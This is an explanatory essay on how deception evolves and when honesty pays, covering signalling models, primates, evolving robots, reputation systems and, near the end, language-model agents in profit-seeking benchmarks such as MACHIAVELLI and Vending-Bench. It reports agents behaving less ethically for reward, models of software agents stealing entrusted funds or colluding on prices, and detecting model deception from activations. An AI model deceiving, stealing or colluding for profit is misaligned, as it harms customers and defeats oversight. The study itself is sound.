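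Let x be the share of senders who lie and y the share of receivers who believe. A liar gets b_s·y − c_s(1 − y) on average, and a truth-teller gets b_s(1 − y) − c_s·y. Lying is therefore better by (b_s + c_s)(2y − 1), which is positive when more than half of the receivers believe. Similarly, believing is better than doubting by (b_r + c_r)(1 − 2x), which is positive when fewer than half of the senders lie. With only two strategies in each role, the replicator equation becomes

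dx/dt = (b_s + c_s) × x(1 − x)(2y − 1)
dy/dt = (b_r + c_r) × y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

| Liars among senders | Believers among receivers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | More than half | Liars increase, believers decrease |
| More than half | Fewer than half | Both decrease |
| Fewer than half | Fewer than half | Liars decrease, believers increase |
| Fewer than half | More than half | Both increase |

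The population passes through these four phases in order and then starts again. If both roles have the same stakes, and at the start 60% of senders lie (x) and 60% of receivers believe (y), each share keeps swinging between 36% and 64%. The swings never shrink because the product x(1 − x) × y(1 − y) stays constant at 0.0576. The population could reach the balance point, where both shares are one half, only if the product rose to 0.0625.

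No strategy here is evolutionarily stable. When all senders lie, doubters can invade if all receivers believe them, and truth-tellers can invade if all receivers doubt them. Even at the balance point, a few extra liars do no worse than truth-tellers, so nothing pushes their share back down. Neither side gains from these shifts, since receivers are right exactly half the time over a full cycle.

### Which side wins in a finite population

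The endless cycle assumes infinitely many agents. Vieira and Fontanari also simulated populations of 100 to 800 senders and as many receivers. At each step, two randomly chosen pairs of a sender and a receiver play the game. If the second pair's sender did better than the first's, the first sender may copy its strategy, and the first receiver may copy the second in the same way. The chance of copying is the difference in payoffs divided by the largest difference possible in either role, so agents copy more readily in the role where payoffs can differ more.

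The shares of each strategy follow the predicted cycle at first, but chance pushes them away from it until one strategy disappears from each role and the shares can no longer change. The senders win if they all lie and the receivers all believe them, or if they all tell the truth and the receivers all doubt them, because the receivers are then always wrong. The receivers win in the other two cases.

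Vieira and Fontanari found that the outcome depends on the ratio

γ = (b_r + c_r)/(b_s + c_s)

which compares the receivers' stakes with the senders'. In large populations, the receivers almost always win if γ is below 1, and the senders almost always win if it is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, each of the four end states is equally likely. One might expect the side with more at stake to win, since selection acts on it more strongly, but it usually loses.

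The side with more at stake loses because its mix of strategies changes too fast. Suppose the senders have ten times as much at stake as the receivers, and that 60% of senders start as liars and 60% of receivers start as believers. In an infinite population, the share of liars would swing between 20% and 80%, while the share of believers would stay between about 40% and 60%. In a finite population, the senders are therefore more likely to run out of one of their strategies first. If the last liar disappears while receivers still include both believers and doubters, the believers are right every time and replace the doubters.

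A strategy can benefit from being rare at the start. In populations of 100, when the senders' stakes were much larger and only 10% of receivers started as believers, believers usually took over. With so many doubters, senders did better by telling the truth, so truth-tellers replaced the liars, and receivers then did better by believing. This effect fades slowly as populations grow.

These victories depend on the absence of new variants. Once every receiver believes and every sender lies, a single doubter would do better than all the other receivers, but the simulation has no way to produce one. The cycle could start again where mutation or invention keeps bringing back lost strategies. Vieira and Fontanari suggest that their result favours subtle, low-risk manipulation, such as emotional posts that social media algorithms spread. The analogy is loose because their model does not represent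 subtlety or exposure, and the stakes affect the outcome only by changing how fast strategies are copied.

### When receivers keep responding to false signals

Most animals face a more complicated choice than the one in the coin game. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give a false predator alarm near food and eat while the others flee. If the others ignored every alarm, they would keep more food, but a real predator might kill them. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* explains that frequent unreliable signals can be evolutionarily stable when ignoring a true signal does great harm and responding to a false one does little.

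Suppose fleeing does a monkey 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real predator does it 100. Fleeing is then worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 100 is real, so callers could lie 98% of the time and still make the monkey flee. The valve buyer, by contrast, stopped hiring as soon as half the claimants could not deliver, because a bad hire cost as much as a good one earned.

Deception is rarer in nature than honest communication, according to *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023). Selection favours receivers that detect deception, and faking some signals would do the deceiver more harm than good.

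### When the ability to deceive is costly

In the coin game, lying takes no more resources than telling the truth. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) instead treats deception as a skill that requires resources, and lets it evolve together with what agents want.

In the model, agents from a very large population meet in random pairs to play a game. Each agent has preferences over the outcomes and a sophistication level of 1 or higher. Its preferences need not match the game's payoffs, so an agent might enjoy punishing cheats even when doing so lowers its payoff. The agent acts on its preferences, but its payoff, minus a penalty for its sophistication, determines how quickly its type spreads. Selection therefore changes which goals are common in the population, while each agent's own goal stays fixed.

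When two agents differ in sophistication, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best response to that false belief. If neither agent is deceived, each sees the other's preferences, and they play an equilibrium based on them.

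Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can be neutrally stable. The exceptions are games in which different outcomes happen to give equal payoffs or totals. If a population settled on a less efficient outcome, newcomers could behave like everyone else towards the existing agents and play the efficient outcome among themselves. They would lose nothing against the existing agents and gain from each other, so they would spread.

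An efficient outcome also has to withstand deceivers. Let g be the most that an agent could gain by breaking with the outcome while its partner sticks to it. The effective cost of deception, c, compares the price of sophistication with its usefulness:

c = the lowest value, over all levels above 1, of (cost of the level)/(chance of deceiving a level-1 agent)

If agents can punish a partner by keeping its payoff below the efficient level, an efficient outcome in which both players act alike is stable if and only if g ≤ c.

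In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose operating at level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and gives it a 20% chance of deceiving a level-1 agent, and no higher level has a lower ratio of payoff lost to chance of success. Then c, the lowest such ratio, is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Cooperation is stable because a rare deceiver averages 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.9, while the cooperators get 3. If the chance of success were 40%, c would be 1.25, the deceiver would average 3.3, and cooperation would collapse.

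Nobody in the stable population deceives anyone. Every agent has the lowest level of sophistication, since greater sophistication lowers fitness and brings no advantage when everyone plays the same way. If sophistication lowers fitness too little to prevent deception, almost all games have no stable population. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population would then cycle between naive cooperation and a mix of agents with different levels of sophistication who play inefficiently.

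By contrast, agents of different levels can coexist in zero-sum games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose level-2 agents always beat level-1 agents by deceiving them, but the skill this takes lowers their score by 1 per game, and level-3 skill lowers it by more than 2. If 10% of the agents are at level 1 and 90% at level 2, a level-1 agent loses 90% of its games and averages −0.9. A level-2 agent wins 10% of its games and averages 0 in the rest, so after subtracting 1 for its skill it also averages −0.9. Everyone would average 0 if nobody could deceive.

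Heller and Mohlin acknowledge that they assume a very powerful form of deception. A successful deceiver gets the outcome it likes best among those where some belief could justify the victim's action. The deceiver knows when it has succeeded, and it can make the victim expect an action that nobody in the population takes. Unlike the valve buyer, the victim does not use Bayes' rule to discount the story. Heller and Mohlin expect sophisticated agents to have less of an advantage if deception is weaker. They conjecture, without proving it, that the efficient outcomes would remain stable.

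Cooperation depends more on another assumption, that agents see each other's preferences perfectly unless they have been deceived. If undeceived agents have any chance of failing to see them, cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma cannot be stable, however much deception lowers the deceiver's fitness, because a defector may meet a partner that has not recognised it. The result is therefore good evidence that a fitness penalty for deception can protect cooperation among agents that know each other's goals, but not among strangers.

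### Machiavellian intelligence

In Heller and Mohlin's model, an arms race in cleverness is usually not stable. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, however, attributes the large brains of monkeys, apes and humans to this kind of arms race. Nicholas Humphrey made the argument in 1976, and Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten later developed it. How well an animal can crack a nut doesn't depend on how clever its neighbours are, but to outwit them it has to be cleverer than they are, so an advance by one puts pressure on the others.

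Another explanation for large brains, which use a lot of energy, is that primates needed them to find fruit, which is scattered and available only at certain times. According to *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, this was the leading hypothesis in the 1980s.

To study deception in primates, Byrne and Whiten asked experts on many species for cases of tactical deception, in which an animal benefits by using ordinary behaviour in a way that another is likely to misread. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* describes a well-known case in which a young baboon gave distress calls near adults with attractive food, though nobody had attacked it.

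Byrne and Corp (2004) used such records to measure social skill in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*. They compared 18 species and found more recorded deception in those with a larger neocortex, the part of the brain involved in perception and higher thought (National Geographic, *Machiavellian Monkeys*). The University of St Andrews' *Monkeying around* presented this as the first demonstration that brain size has "a direct pay-off in social skill".

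A correlation across 18 species does not show that deception drove brain growth. Large brains may have evolved because they helped animals find fruit, and later made deception easier. The records are also mostly anecdotes, and observers may have been quicker to see cunning in a chimpanzee than in a lemur. Species that attract more research will also have more anecdotes of every kind.

It is also hard to tell how much thought lies behind a deceptive act. *Catch me if you can*, a paper on mice that dodge their pursuers, describes four levels of deception proposed by Robert Mitchell. An animal may look like something else, respond automatically to a trigger, repeat a trick that has brought rewards, or intend to deceive. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard a challenger behind it and moved its lips to remove its fearful grin before turning round. It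 may have wanted to look brave, or it may have learned that fights went better when it did this. Only the first explanation requires the chimpanzee to think about what its rival would believe, but the act would count as tactical deception either way.

### How cooperation makes room for deceivers

An animal that can hide its cheating can exploit one that cooperates only with cooperators. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, model this with three strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others, honest defectors openly refuse to help, and tactical deceivers refuse but conceal it.

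Helping costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1.5, in the values that McNally and Jackson use for illustration. Cooperators mistakenly help an honest defector 20% of the time. Suppose that concealment costs 0.1 and works 80% of the time. Cooperators then help a deceiver in 84% of encounters, counting those in which they see through it but help by mistake. In a population of cooperators, the average payoffs are:

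| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.00 |
| Rare honest defector | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 |
| Rare tactical deceiver | 0.84 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.16 |

The deceivers spread where open cheats could not. But once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and concealment lowers their payoff to −0.1 each. Honest defectors get 0, so they replace the deceivers. If concealment worked only half the time, a rare deceiver would get 0.80 and could not spread.

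Deceivers can last only if they become easier to detect as they become more common. McNally and Jackson consider the case where the probability that concealment works equals the share of the population that is not deceptive. With the same costs, the population can then be half cooperators and half deceivers, each with an average payoff of 0.35. An honest defector cannot invade because it would get only 0.15. Everyone does much worse than in a population of cooperators alone, where the average would be 1.

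The model implies that species with more kinds of cooperation should offer more opportunities for deception. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species, adding later reports to Byrne and Whiten's collection. They scored each species from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. They controlled for how closely the species were related and the number of papers published on each.

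| Predictor of recorded deception | Free-ranging animals | Including captive animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation score | 0.96 (standard error 0.34) | 0.72 (0.23) |
| Relative size of the neocortex | 0.83 (0.63) | −0.04 (0.43) |

Cooperation predicted deception in both sets of records, while neocortex size had no significant effect once the analysis included cooperation. This weakens the case that Byrne and Corp's correlation reflects brainpower alone, but it does not rule out a role for the brain. The estimate for free-ranging animals is large and very uncertain, and 24 species are too few to separate several related causes reliably.

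McNally and Jackson call their analysis initial support rather than an authoritative test. It relies on the same kind of anecdotes as earlier work, and the cooperation score records only whether a behaviour occurs, not how often. They think deliberate deception is probably very rare in other species. Their model does not require deliberate deception, because concealment spreads whenever it benefits the animal, even if the animal does not understand why.

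### Robots that evolved to mislead

Biologists can watch robots evolve for hundreds of generations, which they cannot easily do with monkeys. *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which colonies of ten simulated robots searched an arena three metres square that contained food and poison. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from close by. For each twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison.

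Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting others to the food could cause a robot to lose its place there, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and robots sometimes pushed each other away. A small neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot's movements and light. The first robots had random connections and no built-in way to find food or interpret blue light.

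The researchers ran 100 colonies at a time for 500 generations. In each generation they chose the best 20%, then combined and slightly altered their network settings to build the next generation. They varied whether a colony's robots were identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best colonies or the best individuals. They repeated each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

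| Robots in a colony | What the researchers selected | Effect of having blue lights |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best colonies | Better foraging |
| Identical | Best individuals | Better foraging |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better foraging |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse foraging |

In the first three cases, the robots evolved useful signals. When the researchers selected the best colonies of identical robots, for example, the robots lit up near the food in 12 of the 20 runs and near the poison in the other eight. Signalling near food worked better, with an average score of 260 against 197 for signalling near poison. But no colony in this group switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that started signalling differently would have confused the rest.

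Unrelated robots selected as individuals were rivals, and in all 20 runs they tended to switch on their blue lights far from the food. In 17 of the runs, other robots were still attracted to blue light, so the signals led them away from the food. This counts as functional deception, although the robots were too simple to intend anything.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that robots kept approaching a misleading light because the attraction evolved before the deception. Early robots flashed at random, and since they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there than elsewhere. Approaching blue light helped robots find food, which gave an advantage to robots that flashed somewhere else. When a separate experiment forced robots to flash at random, they did evolve to approach the light. The attraction in the competitive colonies weakened over the last 200 generations, so receivers were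 still adapting when the experiment ended.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) examined such accidental clues more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Their robots competed around a single food source, and within a few generations they could find it while still flashing at random. By about generation 500, roughly 60% of the robots never lit up near the food, according to Discover Magazine's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. About 10% still did so most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly attracted to blue light, a third avoided it, and some of the rest were slightly attracted to it.

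A robot can hide food from others by staying dark near it, or mislead them by lighting up elsewhere. Selection did not make either behavior universal. One likely reason is that hiding becomes less valuable as more robots hide. When blue light is no longer a reliable guide to food, fewer robots follow it, so a robot that still lights up while feeding attracts little competition.

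## What makes honesty the better strategy

The valve buyer could not trust its suppliers' bids because it could not check them, false claims carried no penalty, and the parties never met again. If any of these conditions changes, a supplier that cares only about profit may do best by telling the truth. The same can happen if the rules of the contest change or if others can see how the supplier makes decisions.

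### Doing business again

Suppose a supplier deals with the same buyer every month. A lie gains it g once. The buyer discovers the lie with probability q, and the supplier then earns L less in every later month. Future money counts for less than present money, if only because the business may end, so let a dollar next month be worth δ dollars today. Exposure then loses the supplier δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good as lying when

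g ≤ qδL/(1 − δ)

With g = 10, L = 2 and δ = 0.9, a supplier loses 18 if it is exposed. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is 9, which is less than g, so the supplier does better by lying. Raising q to 0.6 increases the expected loss to 10.8 and makes honesty the better choice. A supplier that thinks the buyer may soon close, and so has a δ of 0.8, would lose only 8 and would lie even if exposure were certain.

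*The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) applies this reasoning to a seller who can secretly skip the effort of making a product work. Honest products sometimes break too, so buyers who left forever after one failure would eventually abandon every honest seller. A temporary boycott can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a working product is worth 1, the effort costs the seller 0.5, one honest product in ten breaks, and δ is 0.9. A one-month boycott after each failure is too short, but two months is long enough. With two-month boycotts, the honest seller's future profits are worth about 3.4 today, compared with 2.1 under permanent boycotts and 4 if buyers could see who was honest.

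The temptation to cheat also varies from month to month. In Cabral's example of a lender and a borrower, the borrower may repay in good periods but keep the money in bad ones, when repaying leaves it with less profit. In the valve example, if lying on a single order gained the supplier 30, that would outweigh the 18 it stands to lose, however honest it had been until then.

### Building trust in order to betray it

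A patient liar might behave well until it has a chance for a large gain. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an agent that must decide whether to trust another whose motives it does not know. Because the first agent can judge only by what the other does, the other benefits from building a reputation for reliability. Sobel also describes when the other benefits from choosing to "cash in" that reputation.

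If every opportunistic supplier behaves perfectly until the big order, the buyer cannot tell from a perfect record on small orders which suppliers will cheat. The buyer can protect itself by keeping each order small enough that the supplier would lose more in future business than it could gain by cheating.

A relationship can survive betrayal. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), when trust falls below a lower threshold, the sender admits to low quality until trust climbs to an upper one. It then passes off low quality as high until trust falls below the lower threshold again. A sender can also lie at a steady rate. In the model of *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), a patient sender can keep its reputation as long as it lies less often than a critical frequency.

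A reputation for keeping one's word is more flexible than a reputation for always taking one particular action. A supplier known for delivering in six weeks may lose that reputation if its foundry breaks down, but one known for keeping its word can announce ten weeks instead. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) finds that a patient player can secure a high payoff this way when others are unsure which actions are feasible. Without that uncertainty, the player's payoff may be low.

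One might expect agents with better reputations to be safer, since they have more to lose. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show that this is not always so. In their model, a software agent earns a fee f on each dollar of business that customers entrust to it. It can instead steal a share θ of that business and start again with a poor reputation. A better reputation brings more business, and so both more fees and more to steal. If reputations change slowly, theft becomes more tempting as reputation grows when

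θ > f/(1 − δ)

The right side is the value of the fees on each dollar of business if the agent stays honest forever. The paper's simulations use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. With those values, the right side is 0.6 when δ is 0.9, so the most trusted agents are the most tempted to steal. When δ is 0.95, it rises to 1.2, and a better reputation makes theft less tempting.

### Names that are easy to replace

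Exposure matters little to an agent that can return under a new name. In Cabral's model, when sellers can change names, trust survives only if starting a new one costs more than the saved effort divided by δ, or about 0.56 with the numbers above. The cost could be advertising or a period of low prices. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a similar convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. This supports cooperation, but honest newcomers must accept the poor treatment too.

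People can change their names, but a program can create thousands of identities and have them recommend one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation system can fully resist such attacks if it treats all identities alike. An attacker can copy the whole network of users and ratings with fake identities, and one of the fakes will score as well as the best real user. Some systems avoid this by treating certain identities differently, for example by calculating trust outwards from a known honest user.

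*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard for public blockchain registries where anyone can register a software agent and clients can rate it. It uses records from three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, by which time people had registered more than 170,000 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
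| Rated agents left with no valid reviews after removing the fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can easily open another account and rate the agents from there. These figures show that fake ratings are cheap, but they don't measure how much customers have lost to them. Only 3% to 15% of the registered agents had a valid registration file and a live service, so many of the ratings may be for agents that do no business.

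Two remedies would make fake names less useful. *Anduin* (2026) calculates ratings from completed payments in a way that forces an attacker to spend at least a minimum amount. Counting payments alone would not work, because an attacker can pay itself in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a responsible person or organisation, so that a hundred endorsements from one source count as one.

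A stable name is not enough to support a reputation if the program behind it can change. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that existing reputation methods do not directly address code replacement. An update can change the character of a supplier's software overnight, which rarely happens to its whole sales staff.

Copying can also favour honesty. If 1,000 customers use copies of the same agent and share their experiences, they may soon discover a flaw that one customer would probably miss. Exposure would then damage the business of every copy. This raises both q and L, but only if whoever controls the copies bears the loss and customers know that the copies are the same.

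Forcing a dishonest agent to start again under a new name can be a useful punishment. Gatta and colleagues found that betrayal is generally more attractive when the agent keeps its old name with a lower score, because part of its track record survives. But starting again is little punishment if the new name quickly attracts as much business as the old one.

### Signals that cost more to fake

Strangers can believe each other's signals without a shared history if a signal is harder for a weak sender to send than for a strong one. In the economist Michael Spence's standard example, education takes less effort for able workers, so a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. *Signaling Games* (2007) contrasts such signals with a friend's message, which takes little effort to leave whatever its content.

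Suppose only one supplier bids for the valve contract, which is worth 10 to it, and the buyer asks for a sample batch within a week. A supplier able to make the batch would spend 4 and gain 6 by winning the contract. One that couldn't make it would have to buy the valves elsewhere for 12 and would lose 2, so the buyer can trust a supplier that produces the batch. If buying the valves elsewhere cost only 8, a supplier that couldn't make them would gain 2, and the batch would no longer be evidence of ability.

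The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that extravagant animal displays, such as a peacock's tail, are reliable signals because they handicap the animal. Alan Grafen modeled the idea mathematically in 1990. In his model, a display is an honest signal only if it handicaps a weak animal more than a strong one, however large the handicap is.

Costly signals can waste resources. If 90% of suppliers were able, the buyer could hire without seeing a sample, and the buyer and supplier together would gain 34 on average. Requiring samples screens out the unable suppliers but lowers the average combined gain to 32.4. An able supplier still has to produce a sample if the buyer expects one, because otherwise it looks unable.

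A deposit can separate the two types without this waste. If the buyer keeps a deposit of 15 when the supplier fails to deliver, an able supplier gets its money back and an unable one loses 5 overall. Deposits suit software agents well because a program can hold them and pay them out automatically. Spending computing power is a weaker signal because an honest program must spend as much as a dishonest one, though the requirement can deter an agent from creating thousands of fake identities.

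Deposits have a cost, because the agent could have used the money elsewhere. In Gatta and colleagues' model with δ = 0.9, if the agent must deposit 20% of the business it handles and tying up that money costs it 2% of the deposit each period, theft becomes slightly less tempting as reputation grows, instead of more. If tying up the money costs more than 1 − δ of the deposit per period, a larger deposit can make theft more tempting for the most trusted agents. Within the limits the researchers set, however, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent steal.

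### When silence looks bad

A supplier that can prove its claims may have to reveal even unflattering facts. Suppose an independent test gives each supplier a quality score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. A supplier can show or hide its score but cannot alter it, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect.

If every supplier stayed silent, buyers would assume an average score of 50, so suppliers above 50 would show their results. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would show theirs too. This continues until only a supplier with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing its results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It works even if suppliers don't value honesty, as long as buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

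The argument weakens if disclosure is expensive. If it costs the equivalent of 10 points, suppliers that score below 20 stay silent. A supplier that scores 20 gets 10 after paying for disclosure, which is also the average score of those that stay silent. Silence is also less damaging if some suppliers have no result to show. If half of them were never tested and buyers cannot tell which, tested suppliers that score below about 41 do better by staying silent.

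Software can meet this condition better than people can. An agent can keep a complete record of its actions, so it has little excuse for not producing one. A buyer can also test a copy of the agent thousands of times before hiring it, which nobody can do with a human applicant. But the results are useful only if the buyer can confirm that they came from the program it will hire. ERC-8004 includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of it on the main networks during their study. As with the prosecutor and the judge, whoever chooses the test can also influence the buyer without falsifying the result.

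### Rules that reward the truth

A buyer can sometimes choose rules under which lying gains a bidder nothing. In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the best bidder wins but trades at the second-best bid. Suppose a buyer wants to hire the cheaper of two suppliers. The lower bidder wins, and the buyer pays it the amount of the higher bid. The job would cost our supplier 60, so its profit is as follows:

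| Rival's bid | Supplier bids 40 | Supplier bids 60, its true cost | Supplier bids 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 90 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Bidding its true cost is never worse for the supplier than any other bid. The bid decides whether the supplier wins but not how much it gets, so bidding below cost can only win it extra jobs at a loss, and bidding above cost can only lose it profitable ones. The supplier doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. However, the rule rewards honesty only about cost, so a supplier that can't deliver could still claim that it can.

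Suppliers can also defeat the rule by colluding. Suppose one supplier's cost is 60, the other's is 70, and the buyer will pay at most 100. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and gets 70. If the second agrees to bid 100, the first gets 100, and they can share the extra 30. The second supplier can't profit by breaking the agreement and underbidding the first, because the buyer would then pay it only 60 for a job that costs it 70.

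The buyer could also use a fake name to enter a bid of 61 and pay the winner 61 instead of 70. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) cites research that treats resistance to fake identities as a core requirement where participants use pseudonyms. Running an auction as public code can stop the organiser from changing the rules after seeing the bids, but not from bidding under another name.

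Truthful rules also have unavoidable limits. Suppose five managers vote to choose one of three suppliers, A, B and C. Two vote for A, two for B and one for C, and ties go to A. If the manager who prefers C likes B better than A, that manager gets a better result by voting for B than by voting honestly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, covers voting rules in which at least three outcomes can win, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part. It shows that the only such rule that never rewards a false vote is one that lets a single voter decide everything. The theorem does not apply to second-price auctions because they involve payments and each bidder is assumed to care only about its own profit.

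Payments that make both sides of a trade honest can lose money for whoever arranges them. Suppose a buyer's value for a machine and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each side knows only its own number. A broker could make both honest by arranging a trade whenever the stated value is higher than the stated cost, charging the buyer the stated cost and paying the seller the stated value. But if the value is 80 and the cost is 50, the broker takes in 50 and pays out 80. The broker loses 16.7 per meeting on average, which equals the average gain from trade.

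Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in settings like this, no rule can make every worthwhile trade happen if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them. The best rule in this example allows a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gain. Faster or cleverer software does not change these theorems, because they depend on what each side privately knows and wants.

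### Agents whose character others can see

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a self-interested agent can gain by being trustworthy if others can recognise its character. His "straightforward maximiser" always does what benefits it most at the time, so it defects in a prisoner's dilemma. His "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, even though defecting at that moment would benefit it more.

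Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and x the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both types get 1 when nobody cooperates. Successful cooperation adds 2, exploiting someone adds 4, and being a victim subtracts 1. The average payoffs are

constrained: 1 + 2rm − (1 − r)x

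straightforward: 1 + 4rx

The constrained disposition does better when

m/x > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

If half the population is constrained, the ratio of m to x must exceed 2.5 for constrained agents to do better than straightforward ones. With m = 0.8 and x = 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained agents average 1.7 while straightforward ones average 1.4. If only a tenth of the population is constrained, the ratio must exceed 6.5, so constrained agents need to be much better at recognising one another when they are rare.

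An obvious reply is that seeming trustworthy would be even better than being trustworthy. If straightforward maximisers could imitate trustworthy agents perfectly, x would rise to 0.8, and with half the population constrained, the imitators would average 2.6 against 1.4 for the constrained agents. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. His argument works only if a trustworthy character remains hard enough to fake. Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, also objects that Gauthier does not explain how rational agents come to internalise the disposition.

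A programmer can write the disposition into an agent. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing its move. In a program equilibrium, no player can gain by submitting a different program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

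CliqueBot would reject an equally trustworthy program that differed by one space. FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The programs can prove that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By the theorem, that is enough for such a proof to exist. A program gains nothing by pretending to be cooperative, because FairBot checks what it will do.

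Readable code makes cooperation possible but not certain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Suppliers' bidding programs could also use the same transparency to keep a price-fixing agreement, in which case the suppliers would be dealing honestly with each other at the buyer's expense.

Programs like FairBot meet Gauthier's condition far better than people do, but language-model agents are harder to read. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet prove from these that a model will keep a promise. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used a classifier to detect deception from a model's internal activity, but such evidence is partial, so these agents are closer to Gauthier's translucent people than to FairBot. They can also be harder to trust than people because an owner can show a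 buyer one model and then run another. The buyer therefore needs proof of which model it is dealing with as well as of how that model behaves.

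## Language-model agents competing for money and contracts

Some tests give a language model a business to run or a contract to win and tell it to succeed, without telling it to lie. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, an early test of what agents do for a reward. It used 134 text-based adventure games, and agents trained to maximise their score in them tended to behave less ethically. More recent tests involve buying, selling and bidding.

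### A year of running a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a language model manages a vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and answers complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

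The instructions tell the model that its primary goal is to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that Andon Labs will judge it solely on that balance. At least one version also told the model to do "whatever it takes". A model playing alone has no competing machines, but its suppliers are still rivals in a broad sense, because every dollar they add to the price reduces its profit.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 round, the models knew their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Models could complain to the management about competitors. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received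 the same automatic reply, that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and that nobody intervened.

TechRepublic describes the goal as making more money than the other models, which differs slightly from making as much as possible. If each model is trying to maximize its own balance, the arena is a mixed-motive game, because all the sellers can gain by keeping prices high. If a model is trying only to finish first, an agreement on prices helps it only if it gains more from the agreement than its competitors do, for example by breaking it.

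Press reports sometimes confuse the solo and arena versions of the test. Claude Opus 5 earned its record average balance of $11,182 while playing alone, though TechRepublic attributes it to a year of competition. In the arena it averaged about $7,000, according to TechFeed, which gives the July balances. The September balances in the table come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

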